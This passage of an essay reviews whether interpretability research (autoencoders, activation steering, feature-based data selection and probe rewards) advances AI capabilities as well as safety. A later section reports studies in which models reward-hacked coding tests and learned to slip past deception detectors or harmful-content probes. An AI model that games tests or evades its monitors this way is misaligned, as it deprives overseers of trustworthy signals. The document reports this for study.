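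The probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A single autoencoder feature could not separate even the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did noticeably worse than the probe on new kinds of prompts. Training the autoencoder further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder helped the team notice formatting differences that a detector could have relied on instead of what it was meant to detect, though the researchers thought they could have found these another way. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that simple methods can also find such differences.

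The DeepMind team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority, though it still recommended them for exploring unexplained failures. The team had tested autoencoders only for detection and relied on *AxBench* for evidence about steering, but its argument applied to more than one task. The researchers wrote that if autoencoders were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find cases where they beat simple alternatives.

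*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a later paper, suggests a reason for the poor results. It tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct a model's activity fairly well from directions that the model does not use.

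These results reduce the worry about capabilities, but they also weaken the case for safety benefits, including the main reason for Segerie's later optimism. The linear probe performed best, but its success fits neither side's argument well, because it finds a useful direction with little compute without showing what the direction means.

### Replies and better steering methods

Some later researchers argue that *AxBench* was unfair to steering. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that the concepts in *AxBench* are often very narrow and that its instructions were not designed to test them. Jørgensen and Hansen focused on the labels, matching autoencoder features with the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts, such as "baseball", and keeping the 50 best matches for each forum. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA did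 in *AxBench*.

Prompting still worked better than steering, partly because clearer labels improved prompting too. The comparison with LoRA is only rough, since the LoRA score came from a different and probably harder list of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as a form of controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in commercial products than in research.

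*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) introduced the first steering method to clearly beat prompting, and it works by imitating prompting. A prompt changes a model's internal activity by different amounts at different tokens, whereas basic steering adds the same vector at every token. The new method learns a direction and a gate that varies the steering strength from token to token. It beat both prompting and LoRA on the two parts of *AxBench* where it was tested, one for each Gemma model. It scored higher because its answers expressed the target concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they were noticeably less relevant. The paper also reports that models consistently followed instructions better with a prompt and steering together than with the prompt alone, though some became less coherent.

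That win looks smaller in a broader test. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models and measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, safety and truthfulness as well as fluency. Any steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also did more overall damage. On the larger model, the gated method raised the concept score by 1.30 on the two-point scale but lowered the normalised side-effect measures by an average of 0.12. With instructions in languages other than English, the intended effect usually persisted but the damage tended to get worse.

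*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested steering in more practical settings. In one, a model had to follow simple rules, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding commas. In another, it had to decide whether to use a software tool, ask the user for missing information or decline. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method did slightly better than prompting on first decisions (42.0% against 40.5%), but it succeeded in only 16.25% of the follow-up steps, compared with 24.5% for prompting.

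### Truthfulness

The results above mostly concern topics and styles, which are easy to request in a prompt. Truthfulness is harder to request, because a model may repeat a popular myth even when told to be accurate. The usual test of truthfulness, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that people often answer with a misconception.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) describes a steering method that beat prompting on TruthfulQA in all three models tested, and on tests of personality and emotion. Prompting remained ahead on *AxBench*. The method's developers suggest that explicit instructions work particularly well for controlling a topic. Such instructions probably work less well when the model does not treat its own answer as false.

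When steering raises a model's score on TruthfulQA, the model probably already had both the myth and the correction from its training text, and steering made it more likely to give the correction. The steering vector is unlikely to have added the facts itself, because a few thousand numbers, added in the same way to every answer, can't hold the separate facts behind hundreds of unrelated questions. If accuracy rises without a loss elsewhere, this counts as a capabilities insight as well as a gain in safety.

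### Reasoning

The strongest evidence that steering can improve performance comes from mathematics. Developers turn a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a thinking model, which works through a problem at length before answering. They usually do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct solutions, or by distillation, which trains it to imitate a stronger model's solutions. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied what this extra training adds. The figures below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

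They first trained very small autoencoders, with 5 to 50 features, on the thinking model's activity. They averaged the activity over each sentence so that each feature would correspond to a kind of reasoning step, such as checking an intermediate result or abandoning an approach. They settled on 5 to 15 features for each model.

Next they ran the base model on the thinking model's solutions and marked the places where the two models predicted different tokens. For each kind of step, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to predict the thinking model's token at those places. A small network, trained at the same time, set the strength of the steering.

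They then let the base model solve new problems with the thinking model running beside it. Where the two agreed on the next token, they used that token. Where they disagreed, the thinking model's activity determined which kind of step was due, and the matching vector steered the base model. The researchers measured how much of the difference between the two models this closed:

share recovered = (steered − base) / (thinking − base)

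The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| Base model | Training of the thinking model | Base (%) | Steered (%) | Thinking (%) | Share recovered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1 | 55.2 | 58.6 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9 | 75.7 | 87.6 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 59.8 |
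| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Distillation | 66.5 | 68.1 | 93.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distillation | 63.4 | 69.5 | 97.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Both | 60.9 | 66.3 | 98.3 | 14.3 |

Across three sets of mathematics problems, steering closed on average about 76% of the gap between base and thinking models when the thinking models were trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% when they were distilled. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, steering raised the largest base model's score from 69.5% to 95.5%, close to the thinking model's 97.2%. In the successful cases, the researchers steered only about 5 to 12% of the tokens.

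Each part of the method seems to matter. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, choosing the kind of step at random reduced the share recovered from about 77% to between 20 and 28%. Replacing the trained vectors with random ones of the same length made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones. If so, steering has much less existing ability to draw out in the case of distillation than in the case of reinforcement learning. Among distilled models, larger base models recovered more, which fits this explanation because they presumably know more kinds of reasoning step to begin with. The researchers acknowledge that their method may simply be worse at finding vectors for distilled models.

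The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. The base model with 32 billion parameters scored slightly lower than the one with 7 billion on both MATH500 and GSM8K, which is odd for a much larger model from the same family and suggests that the test understated the larger model's ability. A better prompt might have closed some of the gap without steering. Besides supplying the vectors, the thinking model also determined where to intervene and which step to take, so some of its skill may have entered through those choices.

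The method is no use for getting a stronger model. A developer has to train the thinking model first and then run both models together, which takes more compute than running the thinking model alone and nearly always gives worse answers. Other methods draw out the same ability with less compute. Venhoff and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a minimal form of LoRA recovered 73 to 90% of reasoning performance without needing a second model at inference.

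The explanation could be more useful to developers than the steering. If reinforcement learning mostly teaches timing, developers might look for a quicker way to teach it. Venhoff and colleagues hope their work will lead to more efficient ways of drawing reasoning out of base models. Their research was supported by MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers, and Nanda was one of the advisers. This is therefore interpretability research from the safety community with an openly stated use for capabilities, though the researchers did not use their findings to train a model more cheaply.

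Cai and colleagues describe several ways to steer reasoning without a second model. DenseSteer moves a model's activity toward patterns associated with stronger reasoning, which makes it better at mathematics. SEAL cuts out redundant reasoning, which would save a developer compute on every answer, and also raises accuracy. RISER uses rewards for correct answers to train a small network that combines reasoning vectors to suit each problem.

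These methods come closer than the two-model experiment to making models more capable in practice, but their developers often build and test the vectors on similar problems. For example, *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) built its vectors from 100 problems in the MATH collection and tested them on 500 others from the same collection. It also applied the vectors unchanged to two other models, but both had the same size and architecture as the first.

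Cai and colleagues found that the gains from steering did not consistently carry over to problems unlike those used to build the vectors. A fixed vector may capture an approach that helps with one kind of problem, such as writing out more steps before answering, but is unhelpful for another. A method like RISER, which chooses its vectors afresh for each problem, might avoid this, but it requires training an added component, and a developer willing to train something could fine-tune the model instead.

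## Using internal features to train models and choose their data

Steering changes a finished model while it runs. Developers can also use internal features while training a model, which makes the changes part of its weights. Most of this work concerns post-training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by fine-tuning it on example answers and then rewarding good ones. Features can help them choose the examples, limit what the model learns from them and grade its answers. Researchers built several of these methods to prevent harmful behaviour, but some also save data or money.

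### Choosing examples by the features they activate

Fine-tuning can teach a model more than its developer intended. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, also misbehaves in unrelated conversations. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic's fellows programme, includes a way to identify, before training, which examples would cause such behaviour.

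The procedure starts with a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, an automatic process turns this description into a difference-in-means direction, the persona vector *v*. Each training example, with question *x* and answer *y*, then gets a score:

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

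Here *a* is the model's activity and *y′* is the answer the model would have given by itself. Suppose a training answer measures 7 along the sycophancy vector and the model's own answer measures 2. The score is 5, so training on this example would probably make the model more sycophantic. If the model's own answer already measures 6, the score is only 1, and training on the example would probably change the model less.

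*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, tested this screen on four datasets in which half the examples were harmful. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining the models made the unwanted trait much weaker. The screen worked well when the training examples resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice, but was less reliable when they did not, as with faulty solutions to maths problems. Influence functions, the method that had traced induction heads to repetitive texts, worked better in such cases but took about eight times as long.

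A simpler version measures only the training answer, not the model's own. Kowal and colleagues tested it on a public collection of conversations written by people. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on the whole collection raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its score for "evil" answers from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of examples that measured lowest for evil gave the same instruction score of 67 and an evil score of 0.8. The safety filter therefore removed 95% of the data without reducing capability, though how much the choice of examples mattered depends on how well a random 5% would have done.

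Other researchers select data purely to save training costs. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *H-MSAE*, work at the Chinese retailer JD.com and wanted to pick 50,000 useful examples from a pool of 939,000. They turned each conversation into a vector and trained a sparse autoencoder to split the vectors into concepts, some broad and some narrow. They then built up the selection by repeatedly sampling some candidates and adding the one that most increased

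F = Σ_f φ(Σᵢ ωᵢ zᵢf)

where zᵢf is the strength of concept *f* in example *i*, ωᵢ is a rating of the example's quality, and φ is a function that rises ever more slowly. If φ were a square root and every strength and rating were 1, four examples about cooking would score √4 = 2. Two about cooking and two about chemistry would score √2 + √2, or about 2.8. The method therefore prefers variety.

Models trained on these 50,000 examples did better on average than models trained on a random 50,000 or on the entire pool, at all three model sizes tested. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the selection also beat the rival method MIG by 0.98 points, and choosing the data took about a fifth as long. *Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) reports a more mixed result with only 100 examples. Its selection beat the full dataset by 1.59 points on a combined measure, but the full dataset did better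 on one of the measure's two parts.

The JD.com result is a capabilities insight, but it came more from using an interpretability tool than from understanding a model. The autoencoder analysed vectors from a separate, frozen model, and nobody had to work out what a concept meant to select the data. Cui and colleagues also cite earlier work in which elaborate selection methods did not always beat random choice on larger datasets.

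### Predicting what preference data will teach

In preference training, a developer supplies pairs of answers and trains the model to favour the better answer in each pair. The two answers may also differ in ways the developer did not notice. If the preferred answers happen to contain more bullet points, the model will learn to write more bullet points.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a way to find such patterns before training. The researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on both answers in each pair, grouped features that tend to occur together, and measured how much more often each group was active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the pairs and compared its answers before and after. Predictions based on the measurements explained about 90% of the variation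 in how much the groups changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, at 0.58.

The method also found a fault in Dolci, a widely used public dataset. Some of its pairs favoured answers that complied with unsafe requests, and the model was less safe after training. Goodfire promotes the method to developers who would otherwise have to guess which of 260,000 pairs caused a problem. That is a commercial claim, but the underlying test is good because the researchers made their predictions before training the model. A tool that shows what training will teach a model would speed up ordinary trial and error, as Hobbhahn and Chan expected, whatever the developer wants to teach.

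### Adding or removing a direction during fine-tuning

A developer may want to keep a training example for the skill it teaches but avoid an unwanted trait that comes with it. *Persona Vectors* proposes preventative steering for this. The developer adds the trait's vector to the model's activity at every step of fine-tuning and removes it after training.

Using the vector to make a model more sycophantic during training can keep it from learning to be sycophantic. Suppose the training answers score 5 on sycophancy and the model's own answers score 1. Ordinary fine-tuning would adjust the weights to make up the difference. If the vector makes up the difference instead, the weights don't need to change in that respect. Once the developer removes the vector, the model returns to about 1, while keeping whatever else it learned.

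Two of the persona vectors researchers later tested how much this reduces a model's abilities. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 facts from after its original training. Its accuracy on those facts rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also made things up more often on other subjects. Subtracting a hallucination vector from the finished model solved that problem, but cut its accuracy on the new facts to 37% and lowered its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. With preventative steering, which also solved the problem, accuracy on the new facts was 79% and the MMLU score was unchanged.

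Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in an outside audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data that taught them to hallucinate. MMLU scores hardly changed, as in the earlier result, but the hallucination measure stayed at 70% or more even at the strongest setting. This difference may be because the audit added the vector at one layer, whereas the fact-learning experiment added it at all of them.

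Steering against hallucination also changed how the models handled harmful requests. Fine-tuning had left Llama-3.1-8B complying with 61% of the requests in one test, and preventative steering reduced this to 22%. Steering against sycophancy had small effects that varied by model and test. On Llama, it raised compliance from 8.2% to 11.9%. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller changes may be noise. Still, a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed all of these changes in compliance.

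Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does the reverse. It deletes a concept from the model's activity while the model learns:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

In the earlier example of politeness, the residual stream was (2, 1) and the direction *w* was (0.6, 0.8), which gave a measurement of 2. Subtracting 2*w* leaves (0.8, −0.6), which measures zero. If the deleted concept is malice, the model cannot fit examples of insecure code by becoming malicious, so it has to learn something narrower. Adding the direction can serve the same purpose, because the trait is then already present and training gains nothing by strengthening it. One of the method's developers has since said only that it seems to work to some extent.

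*BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a less strict version. A developer first lets a copy of the model become misaligned through fine-tuning and uses a sparse autoencoder to see which features changed on 44 test prompts. The developer then steers the model with these features to find which ones can cause or repair the misbehaviour, and repeats the fine-tuning from the start with an added penalty whenever those features move in the harmful direction.

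Inoculation prompting is an alternative to these methods that requires no knowledge of a model's internals. The developer adds an instruction to each training example that asks for the unwanted trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. The model can then learn to show the trait in response to the instruction rather than in general. Bhalla and colleagues taught a model five traits, including overconfidence and a habit of mentioning goblins, and found that both inoculation prompting and steering during training substantially reduced them. In a later comparison by other researchers, steering left less sycophancy than inoculation prompting on a maths task, and the two did equally well at preventing emergent misalignment, though the misalignment test had only eight questions.

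Developers can also subtract the vector of a trait they want, so that the model has to learn more of that trait to fit the same examples. Bhalla and colleagues report that their pipeline can amplify traits such as caution with unsafe requests or a playful tone in this way. They expect their arguments to extend to training for reasoning, but they did not test this. If the method worked for a skill such as checking one's own calculations, it would be a capabilities insight.

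### Using features as a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a way to grade answers. A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but checking the facts in a long essay takes a person or a strong model with web search, and either is expensive. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), also at Goodfire, instead graded answers using a model's own internal activity, to reduce false statements by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model.

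They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, check the claims in Gemma's answers to questions about subjects such as law and biology. Using these labels, they trained two probes on Gemma's internal activity. One finds factual claims and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be false. When the second probe raises an alarm, the system asks Gemma in a separate conversation whether to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes, also trained on Gemini's labels, grade the retractions and corrections. The reward is

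reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

with the original Gemma judging the first two. A correction that satisfies the probe but is unreadable therefore earns nothing. Reinforcement learning then adjusted Gemma's weights over 360 steps.

The complete system made 58% fewer false statements than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer errors when it answered without help. Another 13 came from retractions and corrections, and 35 from inserting these into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The system also chose the best of 32 attempts at each correction, which adds computation to every answer. When the researchers gave the untrained model the same alarms and inserted its corrections, it made roughly 31% fewer false statements, so much of the benefit required no reinforcement learning.

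The saving on grading was larger. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 computing rewards for the first 300 steps. They estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,064, or 90 times as much. They still needed Gemini's labels to train the probes. Prompting Gemma to grade its own corrections in words would also have been cheap, but it worked less well. When the researchers picked the best of 256 attempts, choosing with the probes led to a successful correction or retraction nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing with Gemma's written grades. Gemma's internal activity therefore contained information about which corrections were good that was missing from its written grades.

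The training had little effect on other abilities.

| Test | Original model (%) | Trained model (%) | Original model, as Google reports it (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.2 | 67.2 | 71.9 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 55.4 | 55.2 | 85.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 23.3 | 23.0 | 83.8 |
| GSM8K (school-level problems) | 72.3 | 73.0 | 94.4 |

The last column shows a weakness in this check. The original model scored only 23.3% on MATH in Goodfire's testing setup, far below Google's figure, and a test that misses most of a model's ability might also miss some damage to it. Goodfire also measured the reduction in false statements with the same Gemini procedure that produced the training labels, so any consistent mistakes by Gemini would affect both. The researchers audited the labels by hand to limit this problem.

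There are few independent tests of the method. The closest is a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), which trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles and found that a simple probe could identify the model's correct solutions almost perfectly. When Yeung and Ramaswamy added the probe to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. Their model was much smaller than Goodfire's and their task was different, so the project does not refute Goodfire's result, but it does show that a very accurate probe can still make a bad reward.

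### Are fewer errors a gain in safety or in capability?

Goodfire's system corrected 22% of the false statements it caught, retracted 36% and mishandled the rest. A correction, such as replacing a false date with the right one, improves the model's performance and makes people who rely on it safer. A model that instead retracts the date and admits it does not know is more trustworthy, but would score no higher on a history test.

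The trained model's own 10% improvement is a modest gain in capability. It made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become more cautious. Its flat scores elsewhere suggest that it gained no new knowledge and probably made better use of what it already had.

The cheaper grading matters more for capabilities than the reduction in errors. Developers can already reward correct code and mathematics automatically, but they lack an inexpensive reward for work that a program cannot check. If readings of a model's internal activity can supply one, developers could train models on many more kinds of task. Prasad and colleagues mention making code and reasoning less wordy without losing performance, which would save computation on every answer. It is debatable how much of this counts as interpretability, because conventional reward models also end in a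 simple readout of a network's activity, usually from its last layer, and a probe that predicts errors does not explain how the network produces them.

### Goodfire's plan for intentional design

Goodfire presents this experiment as an early step toward a larger goal. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* argues that developers should see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep. In the company's illustration, a model trains on maths solutions written in pirate speech. The researchers compare the training gradient with sparse autoencoder feature directions and find that the text would strengthen features for mathematics and pirate speech, but also for encouraging language and sentences that begin with "So".

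Simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient fails because the model still learns to talk like a pirate in another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms can separate the two lessons, but its essay does not explain how they work. It calls their common principle "not fighting backprop", short for backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients. Goodfire predicts that models will learn from far fewer examples, because a person could give feedback in words and the system would apply it to the right parts of the network.

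That would be one of the largest capabilities insights to come from interpretability, but the essay doesn't measure it. Goodfire also has a financial interest in the idea. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, it announced the plan along with a $150 million funding round that valued it at $1.25 billion. Goodfire says it does not want to build a general superintelligence and sees intentional design as central to alignment. The essay also argues that it would be good to judge interpretability by whether it improves training, because researchers could then measure their progress. This is close to the drift toward capabilities that Payor feared.

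### Can a model learn to defeat the reading?

If a developer penalises a model whenever a detector finds deception, the model can avoid the penalty by being honest or by deceiving in a way the detector misses. The developer could therefore end up with a model that is still deceptive and a detector that no longer works. The forum post *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version of this objection: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." In 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called such training "The Most Forbidden Technique". Amodei advises keeping interpretability as an independent check for the same reason.

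Goodfire's researchers tried to prevent this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The copy processes the trained model's text, so the trained model cannot get a higher reward by changing its own internal activity. It could still learn to write text that misleads the probes, but the gains under Gemini's checks suggest that it mostly learned to make better corrections. The probes also worked about as well on the trained model's activity as on the original's, so they could still serve as monitors after this training.

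*The Obfuscation Atlas* studied a harder case, in which models could cheat on coding tasks by writing the expected test results into their programs. The researchers penalised answers that a deception detector flagged. Some models stayed honest. Others cheated without being flagged, either because they wrote justifications that got past the detector or because their internal representations of cheating changed. A large enough penalty for deception, combined with a penalty for writing differently from the original model, kept all four models honest. These models passed as many tests as ones with no incentive to cheat.

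The same study found that general deception detectors could fail even when they were not part of the reward. After ordinary reinforcement learning that favoured cheating, their accuracy fell from nearly perfect to around chance. A new detector, trained afterwards on the same kind of task, worked perfectly. So avoiding interpretability during training does not guarantee that an existing detector will keep working, but if it fails, the model may still contain the information needed to detect deception.

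Models seem more likely to learn evasion when the honest alternative is harder. Retracting a doubtful claim is easy, so Goodfire chose a favourable case. In another experiment, researchers rewarded models for producing harmful text that a probe did not flag. This left no honest way to earn a high reward, and the models learned to evade some kinds of probe. The difficult cases for safety may resemble this experiment more than Goodfire's, since a developer who most needs to remove deception may be training on a task where deception earns a high reward.

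Developers could also train with one set of tools and test with another. Goodfire suggests using methods that take little compute for training and slower, more thorough ones for a final audit. It concedes that the most successful methods share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so training that makes one fail might make the others less reliable. Nobody yet knows how closely their failures are linked.

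Some defenders think that using internal readings purely to improve capabilities would harm auditing less than using them to make a model safe. Training a model to write tidier code is unlikely to teach it to hide deception, whereas penalising signs of deception might. If this guess is right, the uses that most concern critics of capabilities research are not the ones that most endanger interpretability as a safety tool.

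### Signs of use in production training

There is little public evidence that leading developers train their main models this way. Anthropic has begun to describe interpretability work in its system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. The researcher who gave the cautious verdict on concept ablation considers these uses experimental and says that the company's safety conclusions do not depend on them. Describing a model's internals in an audit is also different from using them to improve its training. A developer who finds a fault in an audit may then fix the data that caused it, but outsiders wouldn't know the two were connected unless the developer reported it.

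Engineers disagree about how hard it is to use internals in training. The same researcher expects leading developers to avoid it unless the gains are large, because their training software is complex and failures are expensive. Another replied that adding a probe to the reward would take a few days and almost no extra memory or computation. If the second view is right, developers' doubts about the benefit, or their secrecy, may explain the small number of known cases more than technical difficulty does.

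Companies can also train against a monitoring signal by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes errors that let a model's chain of thought affect its reward, which Anthropic had intended to prevent. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and developers read it for signs of trouble. The errors didn't involve interpretability tools, but a plan to reserve some of those tools for testing would require similar care to keep them out of training. Redwood Research credits Anthropic with reporting the errors and warns that the controls needed to prevent them will be harder to maintain if AI development speeds up.

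## How interpretability compares with other safety research

Some interpretability findings have helped developers build better models, but so has other safety research. The claim attributed to Anthropic, that interpretability is among the least dual-use kinds of safety research, is comparative, so testing it would require measuring what each kind adds to capabilities and to safety, and estimating how much of this would have happened anyway.

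### What a test would have to measure

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures capability gains, though incompletely, by the compute-equivalent gain. If developers need compute *C* to reach some level of performance with an old method and only *C*/*f* with a new one, the gain is *f*. By that measure, Baichuan saved about a third of the training tokens by shifting keys and values, a gain of 500/340, or about 1.5.

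Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that this unit leaves out some improvements. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it more useful without making its original training more efficient, and a faster way to compute attention can save time without changing the number of arithmetic operations. A comparison in this unit would therefore miss most of the spillover from training on human feedback, as well as the memory savings from research on attention heads, which are among the best-documented uses of interpretability.

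The importance of a gain also depends on how long it lasts. If research on induction heads brought a 1.5-fold gain forward by six months, developers had the equivalent of 1.5 times their compute for those six months, plus anything they built on that gain during that time.

Safety has no comparable unit, but one could count how many hidden faults auditors find with and without a given tool. Barez and colleagues mention a related test in which AI agents investigated other models. The agents got no clear benefit from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. If other tools do no better, interpretability has little safety benefit to weigh against whatever it adds to capabilities.

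"Low spillover" can mean that a field adds little to capabilities in total, or that it adds little per unit of safety benefit. Suppose, in invented units, that one field adds 1 to capabilities and 1 to safety, while a larger field adds 10 to capabilities and 40 to safety. The smaller field has a tenth of the total spillover, but four times as much per unit of safety. Someone whose priority is to avoid speeding up AI would prefer the smaller field, while someone who wants the most safety for a given amount of acceleration would prefer the larger one.

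A field can contribute little to capabilities just because it is ineffective, as Nanda judged interpretability to be in 2023, so a low total doesn't show how the field's safety benefit compares with its capabilities benefit. The forum post *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* borrows the idea of a defender's advantage from biosecurity and argues that interpretability tools, if people use them correctly, improve alignment much more than capabilities. But it warns that some of the tools have no such advantage.

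### Correlations between safety tests and capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic attempt to separate safety from capability. The team, led from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, suspected that many safety benchmarks mainly measure how capable a model is. If so, a developer could train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which is the practice the title refers to.

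The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put all the tests on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differed most:

capabilities score of model *i* = Σⱼ wⱼ bᵢⱼ

Here bᵢⱼ is the model's score on test *j* and wⱼ is the weight of that test. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation between the models. Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation:

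ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. If four models have the same order on both lists except that the middle two change places, ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. The capabilities tests themselves had an average correlation of 67.5%.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities (%) |
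| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 78.7 |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions | 77.7 |
| Discrim-Eval | Similar decisions for different groups of people | 33.2 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4 |
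| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5 |

Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly tracked capability. The result could depend as much on the formula used as on the subject being measured. For calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one common measure had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy and another had 20.1%. They concluded that people cannot reliably tell by argument which safety work is separate from capabilities. This concern also applies to interpretability, since most of the case for and against it consists of such arguments.

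But the study doesn't cover interpretability, because the field had no well-established benchmarks. It also measures whether more capable models do better on safety tests, whereas the worry about spillover is that safety research makes models more capable. On the weapons benchmark, for example, more capable models get worse safety scores, so Ren and colleagues consider it a poor tool for safetywashing. Yet anyone who wanted a model with dangerous knowledge could use the same questions to track their progress.

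The correlations are more useful for judging what people do with interpretability. Steering that raises a model's score on TruthfulQA improves something that developers already get by training larger models, while steering that reduces sycophancy improves something that got worse as models became more capable. This is only a rough guide, because a method might make one model more truthful without improving it at anything else. A better test measures safety and capability scores on the same model before and after the method is applied, as Goodfire did in its experiment with internal rewards. The results cover only that model and cannot show what another developer will do with the method.

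### Human feedback, oversight, evaluations and robustness

Training on human feedback is the clearest case of safety research spilling over into capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives it as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance. Critics credit it with much of ChatGPT's commercial success. Its defenders reply that fine-tuning on good example conversations would have worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted human feedback soon anyway. Even if the defenders are right, the technique has changed commercial AI much more than any known interpretability finding. It has also made models follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests, so its ratio of spillover to safety benefit may be no worse than interpretability's.

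Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. Ren and colleagues argue that many of its methods are ordinary ways to improve answers, relabeled, because QuALITY and GPQA, two datasets the field uses, track capability so closely. They add that people now use the term for work that improves performance in mathematics. Their criticism of the datasets is weaker than it looks. GPQA's creators wanted hard questions for experiments on whether people can get truthful answers from a system that knows more than they do, and the result that matters in those experiments is how often the people, rather than the model, reach the right answer. Still, a method that gives a model reliable feedback on hard problems can also train it to solve them, which developers badly want. Scalable oversight therefore probably has more potential for spillover into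 capabilities than most interpretability research.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities measure models without changing them, so Bucknall and colleagues think these evaluations are unlikely to advance capabilities directly, but they describe several ways it could happen indirectly. A difficult test can become a target that developers compete to beat. Evaluators also look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and these methods can be useful to anyone. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models. This resembles the spillover from interpretability, in that people studying what a model could do also learned how to improve its performance.

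Whether robustness improves with capability depends on the kind of attack. Scores on older language tests with deliberately tricky sentences or added typing errors mostly rose with capability, with correlations of 46 to 82%, but resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, did not. A model that resists jailbreaks is no better at mathematics or programming, so there is a stronger case for counting jailbreak research among the least dual-use safety work than there is for interpretability. Jailbreak research can still have commercial value, because companies are more willing to deploy a model that outsiders cannot easily misuse.

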